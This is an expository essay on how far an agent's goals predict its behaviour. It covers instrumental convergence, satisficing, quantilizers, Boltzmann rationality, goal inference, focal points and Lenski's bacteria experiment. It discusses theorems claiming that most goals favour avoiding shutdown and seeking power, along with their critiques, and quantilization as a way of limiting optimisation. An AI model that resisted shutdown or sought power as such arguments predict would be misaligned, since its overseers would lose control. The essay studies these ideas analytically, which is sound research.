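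The agent is certain to choose the larger option if that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, because any agent can then get a little more of whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power can have roughly this effect. He also argues that survival and information make more lotteries available, at least in idealised cases. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, and one that acquires free information can ignore it.

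Few real choices are this simple. For example, a driver who spends ten minutes refuelling gives up the chance to arrive ten minutes earlier. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of options and still predict which option in each pair a random agent is more likely to choose.

In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control. With ten outcomes, it can exclude one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will exclude that outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome will raise its probability to 25%, because excluding a different outcome would give the preferred one only an 11% chance. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot predict the choice, because that requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

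Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may not help much with prediction. He expects it to help more with agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would make the ability to bring about almost any outcome attractive.

### Counting goals and weighing them

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises predictions based on what most goals favour. He mainly criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that collect rewards from the states they visit. Turner and colleagues generate alternative goals by swapping the rewards between states. They prove, roughly, that at least as many of these goals favour an option that keeps more states within reach as favour one that keeps fewer. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state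 for ever, so most of the goals favour avoiding it.

Thorstad's counterexample adds Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, each corresponding to a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If this predicted what agents do, teaching them about Dreamland would be an easy way to keep them harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. But then the number of states is no longer a guide to behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is a single state does not show that agents will avoid it.

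The fuel forecast has the same weakness. About 922 of the 1,024 destinations require refuelling. If a mapmaker lists one nearby car park as 9,000 numbered bays, the proportion falls from 90% to about 9%, even though the driver has not changed.

Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on its own goals, so what it would do with other goals is little evidence of what it will do. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors the thought of robbing her. There are many other ways to harm her, but that doesn't make it much more likely that he could have been someone who would harm her. Showing that an agent could easily have had different goals would require looking at how it learned the ones it has. Even a means that serves many of an agent's goals can conflict with others, which is why Thorstad would not rob a bank even though the money would help him in many ways.

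The mixture formula requires P(g), the probability of each goal, and counting goals provides it only if they are all equally likely. A wrong count can be worse than no forecast. Suppose most people in the city make short trips, and only 20% of trips require refuelling. An observer who counts places on the map and forecasts a 90% chance of a fuel stop will score about 1.3 bits worse, on average, than the 1% baseline. The forecast would beat the baseline only if more than about a third of trips required refuelling.

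Thorstad's criticism leaves part of Tarsney's argument intact. If one option makes available everything that another does, it is at least as good for any agent that maximises expected utility, however goals are counted. This doesn't show that Dreamland is at least as good as shutdown, because Dreamland doesn't include the shutdown state. But Tarsney's results that compare options after relabelling their outcomes do depend on treating all outcomes alike, as do the figures of 75% and 95%. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have randomly generated goals.

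### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Learning the goal doesn't always make a system predictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has watched an AI system in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. In their main results, the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise but doesn't know its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

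A system is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. It must then treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the better of two levels. The observer knows that the system's goal is for as many patients as possible to recover.

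In the original data, 40% of patients had the better blood pressure without the extra drug. Treatment A cured half of them, and B cured all of them. The extra drug changes nothing for patients like these. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how either treatment works at the better blood pressure, so each might cure anywhere from none to all of them. Treatment A could therefore cure 20% to 80% of the new patients, and B 40% to 100%.

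In B's worst case, B cures 40% of patients and A cures 80%, so B's advantage is −0.4. In A's worst case, A cures 20% and B cures 100%, so A's advantage is −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other had a positive advantage even in its worst case. Since both worst-case advantages are negative, the system might choose either treatment.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this reasoning to any change that fixes some variables at known values. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if, given the data, its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. Otherwise, the better decision differs among the world models that fit all the observations.

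The system is easier to predict if the new situation was common in the old data. Suppose 90% of the original patients had the better blood pressure, and B cured all of them while A cured half. B would then cure at least 90% of the new patients and A at most 55%, so the observer could rule out A.

Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the original data exactly. In one, treatment A cures 20% of the new patients and treatment B cures 80%. In the other, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. If one of these models is true and the system knows which, the observer can forecast an 80% recovery rate without knowing which treatment the system will choose, just as the passenger can forecast reaching the airport without knowing the turns.

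But a system that is right about the original patients may be wrong about the new ones. If B is the better treatment and the system relies on the model that favours A, it will choose A and cure only 20% of patients. The premise that the driver knows the city well enough fails here. The observer knows the goal, but can't tell whether the system's model is accurate enough to achieve it in the new environment.

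This also affects how an observer should judge a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes assessing an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. By that standard, a system that chose A because it believed A was better could still be trying to help the patients recover.

The observer can predict less when it has less information about the new environment. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer and the system know that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the observer can't use the system's old behaviour to rule out any decision. Both worst-case figures then fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

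The bounds also get wider if the observer is unsure of the goal. Suppose the system has developed its own definition of recovery, which only partly matches the recorded one. If the two definitions agree on at least 90% of the recorded recoveries in every group, the worst-case figure falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for B and from −0.8 to −0.82 for A. If the observer knows of no link between the definitions, both figures are again −1.

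## Satisficers and weak optimisers

The medical system was hard to predict because the observer didn't know what it believed. Even an observer who knows both a system's goal and its beliefs can make a poor forecast if the system doesn't get as close to the goal as it could. The system may stop once the result is good enough, or keep trying but make mistakes.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

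In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon challenged the idea that people work out the consequences of every option and pick the best. He saw no evidence that anyone makes those calculations when facing a complicated choice. In his alternative, a person looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches their aspiration level, the lowest result they count as satisfactory. Simon called this satisficing.

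One of his examples is a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller would rather get $25,000 than $16,000, but he has to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next. An observer who knows the seller's acceptance price can predict that the house will sell for at least $15,000, but not who will buy it.

To predict the buyer, the observer would need to know the order of the offers, which depends on events outside the seller's control. In chess, the order in which a player considers moves depends on the player's own thinking. A player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking for another. Simon thought it very hard to predict which mate that would be, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine their options.

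Simon later used the term "substantive rationality" for behaviour that suits a person's goals within the limits of the situation. To predict what such a person will do, an observer needs to know only the goals and the situation. For a satisficer, the observer also needs to know the order in which the person considers the options and the rule for stopping the search.

Someone who takes the first offer above a threshold may be optimising rather than satisficing. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the end. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day he should accept anything above $15,000, and on the first day anything above $16,250. These thresholds give him the highest possible expected price. Simon derived the general version of this rule, but pointed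 out that it requires almost complete information about future offers. He expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

Knowing the threshold can also help predict how a system will behave on either side of it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies of foraging animals that need a certain amount of food. They tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to fall short and reliable ones when they expect to have enough. A commenter under *when to use quantilization* predicts a similar split among teachers who earn a bonus if their pupils' test scores pass a fixed mark. Good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test because they expect to earn the bonus anyway, while weaker teachers will teach to it.

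### A list of 1,024 flats

Suppose someone chooses from a list of 1,024 flats, and the baseline gives each flat the same probability. If 512 flats meet his standard and the observer knows which they are, the predictive gain is log₂(1,024/512), or 1 bit. If only 8 flats meet it, the gain is 7 bits. If only the best flat meets it, the gain is 10 bits, the same as for a maximiser whose favourite flat the observer knows.

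The choice is therefore hard to predict because the threshold is loose, not because the agent satisfices. A maximiser who liked 512 flats equally, and preferred them to all the others, would be just as hard to predict.

Thresholds can also move. Simon suggested that people raise their standards when acceptable options are easy to find and lower them when they are not, which would tend to leave only a few acceptable options. Having fewer acceptable options helps an observer who can tell how far the standard has moved. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the flat-hunter would accept any of the 512 flats or only the best 8. The gain is then about 3.1 bits, which is less than the average of the gains for the two standards, 1 and 7 bits, because the observer doesn't know which standard applies.

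### When the search is easier to simulate

The flat-hunter with the loosest standard is the hardest to predict from his goal but the easiest to simulate. If he takes the first acceptable flat on a list, an observer with the same list can predict his choice by checking each flat in order until one meets his standard. The table shows how many checks this takes on average if the acceptable flats are in random positions on the list.

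| Acceptable flats | Gain from the goal alone | Checks needed to simulate the search |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 64 | 4 bits | 16 |
| 8 | 7 bits | 114 |
| 1 | 10 bits | 513 |

The simulation identifies the right flat every time, which is worth 10 bits in every row. With 512 acceptable flats, it takes two checks on average. A forecast from the goal alone scores −9, so in the budgeted comparison the advantage of attributing the goal, A, is −9 bits for an observer who has enough budget for either method. The forecast may also require more work than the simulation, because an observer who doesn't already know which flats are acceptable has to check every flat before giving each a probability. The airport passenger didn't need to do this because he already knew which place the driver was aiming for.

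Like the ball on the mountain in *Optimization*, this flat-hunter is easier to predict by simulating each step. The simulation uses his standard only to test each flat, much as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with 20 °C.

Knowing the goal still helps an observer who can't see the list or who asks a less detailed question. If the flat-hunter insists on two bedrooms, the observer can safely predict that he will have two bedrooms, in any city where he can find such a flat. The prediction would hold even if the list were reshuffled, though he would probably take a different flat.

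### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer limits its optimisation by choosing at random from a set of good options. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to a maximiser, which might make money on the stock market without regard for whether it caused a crash. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the quantilizer as a way to make satisficing precise.

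A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition that makes the predictive gain easy to calculate. Suppose the cut-off falls neatly between two actions. The actions above it have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For an observer who knows D, q and the ranking, and who uses D as the baseline, the gain is

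G = Σ (D(a)/q) · log₂[(D(a)/q)/D(a)] = log₂(1/q),

where the sum runs over the actions above the cut-off. At q = 0.1 the gain is about 3.3 bits. Every halving of q adds 1 bit.

If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, the gain is less than log₂(1/q). With five equally likely actions and q = 0.1, the quantilizer always picks the best one, so the gain is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. The gain cannot exceed log₂(1/q), because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

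The same limit underlies Taylor's safety guarantee. If no action becomes more than ten times as likely, expected harm of any kind can't be more than ten times what it was under D. Stronger optimisation raises both the most an observer can gain from knowing the goal and the most harm an oversight in the goal can cause. Over ten independent choices, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely, and the gain can reach 33 bits. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

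With D uniform over the 1,024 flats and q = 1/128, a quantilizer picks at random from the best eight. The gain is 7 bits, as it was for the satisficer with eight acceptable flats. But the observer can't improve on this by simulating the quantilizer without also knowing the random numbers it will use.

A quantilizer can even be easier to predict than a maximiser. Suppose that people only ever choose 16 of 1,024 possible actions, each equally often, and that q = 1/8. An observer gains 6 bits over a uniform baseline by knowing which actions people choose, and another 3 by knowing which two of those actions rank highest. A maximiser might instead choose one of the other 1,008 actions, for reasons that the observer can't work out. MIRI's example is a system that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if D assigns it a very low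 probability.

MIRI also objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. The flat-hunter could hire an agent who always finds the best flat. Knowing that the flat-hunter wants an acceptable flat would still give an observer only 1 bit of information about the outcome, and the observer would have to know about the agent to predict it more precisely.

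Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using 901 recorded runs of a car in a valley, 3,835 of a hopping robot and 380 of a pinball game. The stated goals were to move right, lean forward and score points, respectively. Carey ranked the runs by how well they met the stated goal and trained networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. As q fell, scores on the stated goal rose for the car and the robot but showed no clear trend in pinball. The formula for the gain assumes an ideal quantilizer, and a network trained on a limited number of runs may not behave like one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most methods for limiting optimisation had not yet been tested in the most advanced AI systems.

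### Mistakes that become rarer as they become more costly

Many systems try to get the best result but sometimes fail. The most common model of such systems takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. If U(a) is the value of option a, the system chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum covers all the options b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows, the system becomes more and more likely to choose the best option. Mistakes that cost a lot are less likely than mistakes that cost little. With two options, the model produces the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula.

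Suppose the best of the 1,024 flats has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. The table shows how an observer's gain depends on β.

| β | Chance of choosing the best flat | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 10 bits |
| 10 | 96% | 9.3 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 6.6 bits |
| 6 | 28% | 2.0 bits |
| 4 | 5% | 0.2 bits |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 bits |

At β = 4, the flat-hunter is about 55 times as likely to choose the best flat as any other particular flat. The gain is still small because the other 1,023 flats together account for 95% of the probability. A system can therefore prefer its goal quite strongly and still be nearly unpredictable if it has many other options.

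With a uniform baseline, the gain never falls as β rises from zero. Its rate of change is

dG/dβ = β · Var(U)/ln 2,

where Var(U) is the variance in the value of the chosen option, and a variance can't be negative. The number β means little without the scale of the values, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. The mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time has a β of about 0.69 if MacDermott and colleagues count cheese as +1 and no cheese as −1.

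*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar parameter as "optimization pressure". Lowering it keeps an agent's behaviour closer to a baseline distribution. The paper argues that if a stated reward captures too little of what people value, a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe by maximising it, while a more limited agent could use it to improve on present performance.

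People's mistakes are often less random than the Boltzmann model assumes. Suppose 80% of drivers always take the correct turn at a confusing junction, and 20% always take the wrong one. An observer who treats each turn as a fresh random choice will keep giving a driver an 80% chance of getting it right, however often that driver has got it wrong. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) puts the probabilities on whole policies instead of separate choices, so an observer who has seen a driver take this junction once can predict all of that driver's later turns there.

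### Goals that may be out of reach

When a computer program searches for a proof of a mathematical conjecture, there may be no proof to find. If the program checks its work, an observer can be confident that any proof it announces will be valid, but can't tell from this whether it will announce one.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a proof exists, and that the program would find an existing proof five times out of six. The chance of success is then 50%, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. A program that never misses an existing proof would raise the chance only to 60% and reduce the uncertainty only to about 0.97 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether a proof exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every statement of standard logic, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936.

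As with evenly matched chess players, the gain would be large over a baseline such as a program that prints random symbols, but the observer still could not tell whether the search will succeed.

Satisficers can face the same problem, because their aspiration level may be higher than anything available. Simon wrote that people whose search fails may lower that level or look for more options, and he called those who rely more on the second response more persistent. After a month without success, one flat-hunter may accept a smaller flat and another may start looking in the next town. An observer who knows only what they both wanted at the start can't predict how each will respond.

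Shinriki and colleagues analyse a simple rule for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. The rule gives each machine the value

(its share of past plays) × (its average payoff − S),

where S is the aspiration level, and then chooses the machine with the highest value. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. If S is 0.5, only the better machine is satisfactory, and the player eventually settles on it. A forecast that it will be the next choice is then worth about 1 bit over a coin toss.

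If S is 0.9, neither machine is good enough. Both values are negative, and a machine with few plays has a value closer to zero, so the player keeps going back to whichever machine has had too few plays. In the long run the better machine gets 62.5% of the plays. An observer who knows only this proportion gains about 0.05 bits. If S is 0.3, both machines are satisfactory and the player may stay with either. The observer therefore learns most when only one machine can meet the standard. Whatever S is, anyone who has recorded all the plays and payouts can calculate the next choice exactly, except when there is a tie.

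In their simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting the aspiration level in response to evidence reduced the player's expected losses.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

A system's goal is harder to infer if the system might make mistakes. Someone who always rents the cheapest flat may want a low rent and be good at getting it, or may want a high rent and be consistently terrible at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't rule out the second explanation.

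One model divides a person into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the policy that the person follows. Whatever that policy is, every reward function has some planner that makes the pair compatible. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

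An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are almost as short as that:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
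- The person wants only to take exactly the actions that the policy prescribes, and takes them.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

A sensible explanation has to contain more information, because it must separate what the person wants from their mistakes. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of their spending would have to specify how strong this bias was for each product, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples like this.

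They prove that the goal can be reversed, by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, without changing the policy and with very little added to the description. If the minus signs add 2 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the original pair four times as probable as the reversed one. The odds stay at 4 to 1 however much behaviour the observer sees, because both pairs predict the same actions. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

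None of this makes the person harder to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and every compatible pair gives the same perfect forecast. The differences between the pairs matter when someone wants to act on the person's goal. For example, an assistant who concluded that the tenant wanted a high rent would book the most expensive flat in the city.

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence avoids the reversed goal by giving credit only for goals that the system achieves. A system that always rents the cheapest flat scores poorly on the goal of a high rent, because almost any policy, including some very short ones, does at least as well. This builds in the assumption that systems are usually good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative" and argue that people must share some of them, since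 people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Looking inside the system can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in, although Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She may want to win money and be judging by the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. If her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and has her stay in when they favour her, she appears to want the money. But an observer must first establish that the quantity in her head represents her chance of winning.

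### Inferring goals and planning limits together

Requiring β to be positive in the Boltzmann model is one normative assumption. It implies that someone who chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time prefers tea, whereas a negative β would imply that they prefer coffee. But the assumption can mislead when people make systematic mistakes, so several researchers have tried to infer a person's goals and limitations together.

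Suppose a flat-hunter has chosen the cheapest of the first ten flats on a list of 1,024. Some flats further down are cheaper, and some flats both among the first ten and further down are nearer the park. The observer considers two possible goals, a low rent and a home near the park, and two possible planning limits, reading the whole list and reading only the first ten entries. The observer initially treats all four combinations as equally likely. In each case, the flat-hunter makes the intended choice 90% of the time and otherwise picks any flat at random.

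An observer who assumes that he read the whole list learns nothing about his goal. He chose neither the cheapest flat nor the one nearest the park, so under either goal the choice would be a random slip with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An observer who allows for the shorter search gives the same choice a probability of 90% if he wants a low rent. The probability that he wants a low rent and reads only ten entries then rises from 25% to more than 99.9%. On a new list, this observer can forecast that he will choose the cheapest of the first ten flats, a gain of about 8.5 bits.

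The inference works because the observer left out perverse planners, which choose the worst option for their goal. A flat-hunter who wanted a high rent and always chose the worst of the first ten flats for that goal would also have chosen the one with the lowest rent.

Recent methods consider many kinds of limitation:

- *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the Boltzmann formula to infer both goals and beliefs. A person who walks past a café may not want coffee, or may think that the café is closed.
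- *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory, and cites earlier work by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas that explains irrational choices by a limited budget for inference.
- *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a demonstrator intends by modelling a planner with limits on both the choice of tasks and the details of movement. It represents possible intentions as short computer programs, so the observer doesn't have to list every goal in advance.
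- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models of rational inattention, in which people make mistakes because information is costly to acquire.

Each method rules out some explanations in advance, so its conclusions are only as reliable as that choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead learns how behaviour relates to goals from examples with known goals. The method performed close to the best possible level on an earlier test of inference from flawed behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

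The known goals in the training examples take the place of a normative assumption. They show that a certain kind of clumsy movement accompanies a certain goal, so the reversed explanation doesn't fit. This works only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples and someone knows the goals in those examples. The goals are easy to know when an experimenter has assigned the tasks and much harder when people have chosen their own.

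## Goals that many incompatible end states satisfy

The flat-hunter who accepts any of 512 flats becomes easier to predict if he raises his standard. A higher standard doesn't help when a system already gets the best possible result and several results tie for best. If the tied results differ in what the observer wants to predict, knowing that the system is a perfect maximiser isn't enough to predict it.

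### Ten drivers and two sides of the road

Suppose ten drivers are about to start using a new road, and all they want is to avoid collisions. Each chooses to drive on the left or the right, and any two who choose differently will eventually meet head-on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the drivers to sides, and only two are safe: all on the left or all on the right.

If the baseline gives all 1,024 assignments the same probability, and 2 of them count as success, an observer who is certain that the drivers will succeed gains log₂(1,024/2), or 9 bits. But this doesn't help a newcomer work out which side to drive on, because the chance that the drivers use the left is still 50%.

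The 9 bits record whether each of the other nine drivers is on the same side as the first, with 1 bit per driver. The remaining bit records which side the first driver chose.

The newcomer already knows what the drivers want, unlike someone who has to average over a stranger's possible destinations. If he asked them, they could only say that they wanted to be on the same side as everyone else. He couldn't predict the side any better if they were better planners, because there is no better result for them to find.

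When incompatible end states satisfy a goal equally well, something other than the goal must determine which one occurs, such as chance, history or a rule for breaking ties. A route planner that finds two equally short routes to the airport may return the one it found first. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Swedish drivers wanted to avoid collisions just as much before the switch as after it, so an observer could not have used that goal to predict which side they would drive on.

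For the newcomer's question, the best forecast from the goal scores −1 bit, while a forecast based on yesterday's traffic scores 0. Attributing the goal therefore has an advantage of −1 bit in the budgeted comparison, even though the drivers pursue that goal perfectly.

### How the grouping of outcomes changes the gain

Each question about the drivers sorts the 1,024 assignments into groups, and the observer has to predict the group.

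| Question | Baseline | Forecast from the goal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side will each driver choose? | 1/1,024 for each assignment | 1/2 for each safe assignment | 9 bits |
| Will everyone avoid a collision? | 0.2% yes | 100% yes | 9 bits |
| Will the first two drivers choose the same side? | 50% yes | 100% yes | 1 bit |
| Will the first driver choose the left? | 50% yes | 50% yes | 0 bits |

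A general rule gives these figures. Let r be the share of the baseline probability that lies in the target set, and let r(c) be the same share within group c. Suppose the observer is certain that the system will reach its target set but has no further information about where in the set it will land. The forecast for each group is then its baseline probability multiplied by r(c)/r, and the gain is

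G = Σ p(c) · log₂(r(c)/r).

The gain is zero exactly when successes make up the same share of every group. For example, the first driver is on the left in 512 assignments and on the right in 512, and each half contains one safe assignment, so the goal makes neither side more likely. Merging groups can leave the gain unchanged, as in the first two rows, or reduce it, but can't increase it.

Suppose a driver wants to reach any petrol station, and a river divides the 1,024 possible stopping places equally, with 384 of the 512 petrol stations on the north bank. An observer who knows the goal can give the north bank a 75% chance instead of 50%, a gain of about 0.19 bits. If each bank had 256 stations, the gain would be zero.

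So how well a goal predicts a system depends on what you want to know about it. Knowing the ten drivers' goal gives 9 bits of information to an insurer who wants to know whether they will crash, but none to the newcomer.

### What tells people where to meet

Wanting to agree on a side of the road isn't enough to make drivers agree. If ten drivers each tossed a coin to choose a side, they would avoid a collision only once in 512 tries on average. Each driver needs some reason to expect the others to choose a particular side.

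The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people find reasons to choose one of several acceptable options. In one of the problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), two parachutists land in unfamiliar country with identical maps and must meet without communicating. Any place will do if both choose it. According to the writer Brian Colwell, seven of the eight people who tried the problem chose the bridge on the map.

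Suppose the map showed 16 possible meeting places. Two parachutists who picked at random would meet about 6% of the time. If each independently had a 7/8 chance of going to the bridge, they would meet there about 77% of the time. An observer who knew this would have about 3 bits of information about where either of them was going, while an observer who knew only that they wanted to meet would have none.

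Schelling called such a place a focal point. The American Economic Association describes another of his problems, in which people have to meet in New York City without having arranged a time or place. A common answer was noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling writes that a solution can stand out because of precedent, analogy, symmetry, accidental arrangement or who the people are, among other things. He adds that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

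None of this knowledge is about the goal. Two tourists who had never heard of Grand Central would want to meet just as much, but would probably go somewhere else. If the map had left out the bridge, the parachutists would have had the same goal but needed a different place to meet.

A public forecast can create a focal point. If the radio announces that everyone will drive on the left, each driver has a reason to do so, though announcing the right would have worked equally well. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who hears a forecast of his next move has a reason to change it.

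Focal points also matter when people's interests partly conflict. In one of Schelling's bargaining problems, two people each name a sum of up to $100. If the sums total $100 or less, each person gets what they named. Otherwise both get nothing. In whole dollars, 101 pairs of demands total exactly $100, and in each pair neither person could do better by changing only their own demand. If every demand is equally likely under the baseline, knowing that the pair will total $100 provides about 6.7 bits of information, but it doesn't help predict who will get more. An even split stands out because it is symmetrical, although almost any other split would be better for one of the two people.

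Game theorists rarely studied focal points in the decades after Schelling's book, partly because focal points seemed more sociological than economic, according to the American Economic Association. Myerson (2009) notes that Schelling worked mainly through particular examples instead of general mathematical theories. Predicting the meeting place therefore tends to require knowing about the particular people and map.

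### Target sets with more than one member

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation in a way that allows several end states. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a building site, including the builders. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the finished house still matches the plans.

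A tree's target set contains every arrangement of its branches and leaves at full size. Cutting off a branch will probably change the tree's final arrangement, but won't stop it from growing. An observer who knows the target set can predict that the tree will reach full size, but not where its branches will be.

Flint compares optimising systems in three ways:

- how large a disturbance they can withstand, and of how many kinds
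- how clearly they divide into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on
- whether a tiny change could give them a different target set

None of these tells an observer where in its target set a system will land.

One of Flint's examples of a system with a single target has two targets. It is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at both √2 and −√2. Flint says that someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running and still get the same answer, but if they overwrite it with −1, the program settles at about −1.414. An observer can predict that the square of the result will be 2, but needs to know the sign of the guess to predict the sign of the result.

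The definition also depends on how someone groups the end states. Flint denies that a table of moving billiard balls is an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where the balls come to rest. But cutting a branch also changes a tree's final shape. If the target set were "all the balls at rest", the table would reach it after any ordinary nudge. That set is also tiny compared with the set of states in which the balls are moving, if speeds count as part of the configuration. The tree seems a better example because people care whether it reaches full size, whereas with billiard balls they care where the balls stop.

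### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have measured how much the results of natural selection vary when the conditions are the same. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded in 1988, six from each of two strains that differed only in a neutral genetic marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold (about 6.7 generations) until the glucose runs out. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so each population relies on its own mutations. The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive.

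Researchers measure fitness by growing an evolved population together with a reference strain and comparing their growth rates. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, measured nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They left out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them. Average fitness rose over both intervals in all nine. If each population's three measurements were equally likely to come in any order, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10 million. An observer certain of it in advance would have gained about 23 bits. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after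 61,500 generations, so the other three improved as well.

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) gives its concentration as 1,700 micromoles per litre, compared with 139 for glucose. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to use the citrate. Much stronger versions had taken over by about 33,000 generations, and the population grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had gained the ability by August 2024, when the Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* marked that milestone.

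All twelve populations had the same medium and the same pressure to grow quickly, so knowing about the pressure could not have helped an observer predict which one would use citrate. Even an observer who knew that exactly one would do so could only have given each population a 1 in 12 chance, which leaves about 3.6 bits of uncertainty.

History accounts for at least part of the difference. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount revived frozen bacteria from different times and let them evolve again. He found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, so earlier mutations must have made it easier to evolve.

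Leon and colleagues tested the first step by adding an equivalent of the crucial mutation to bacteria from different times. The mutation was probably slightly helpful in the ancestor, but it was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. They conclude that early citrate users would have lost out to rivals with more useful mutations. The ability could spread only in a lineage where the first step was still helpful, and only after such competition had slowed.

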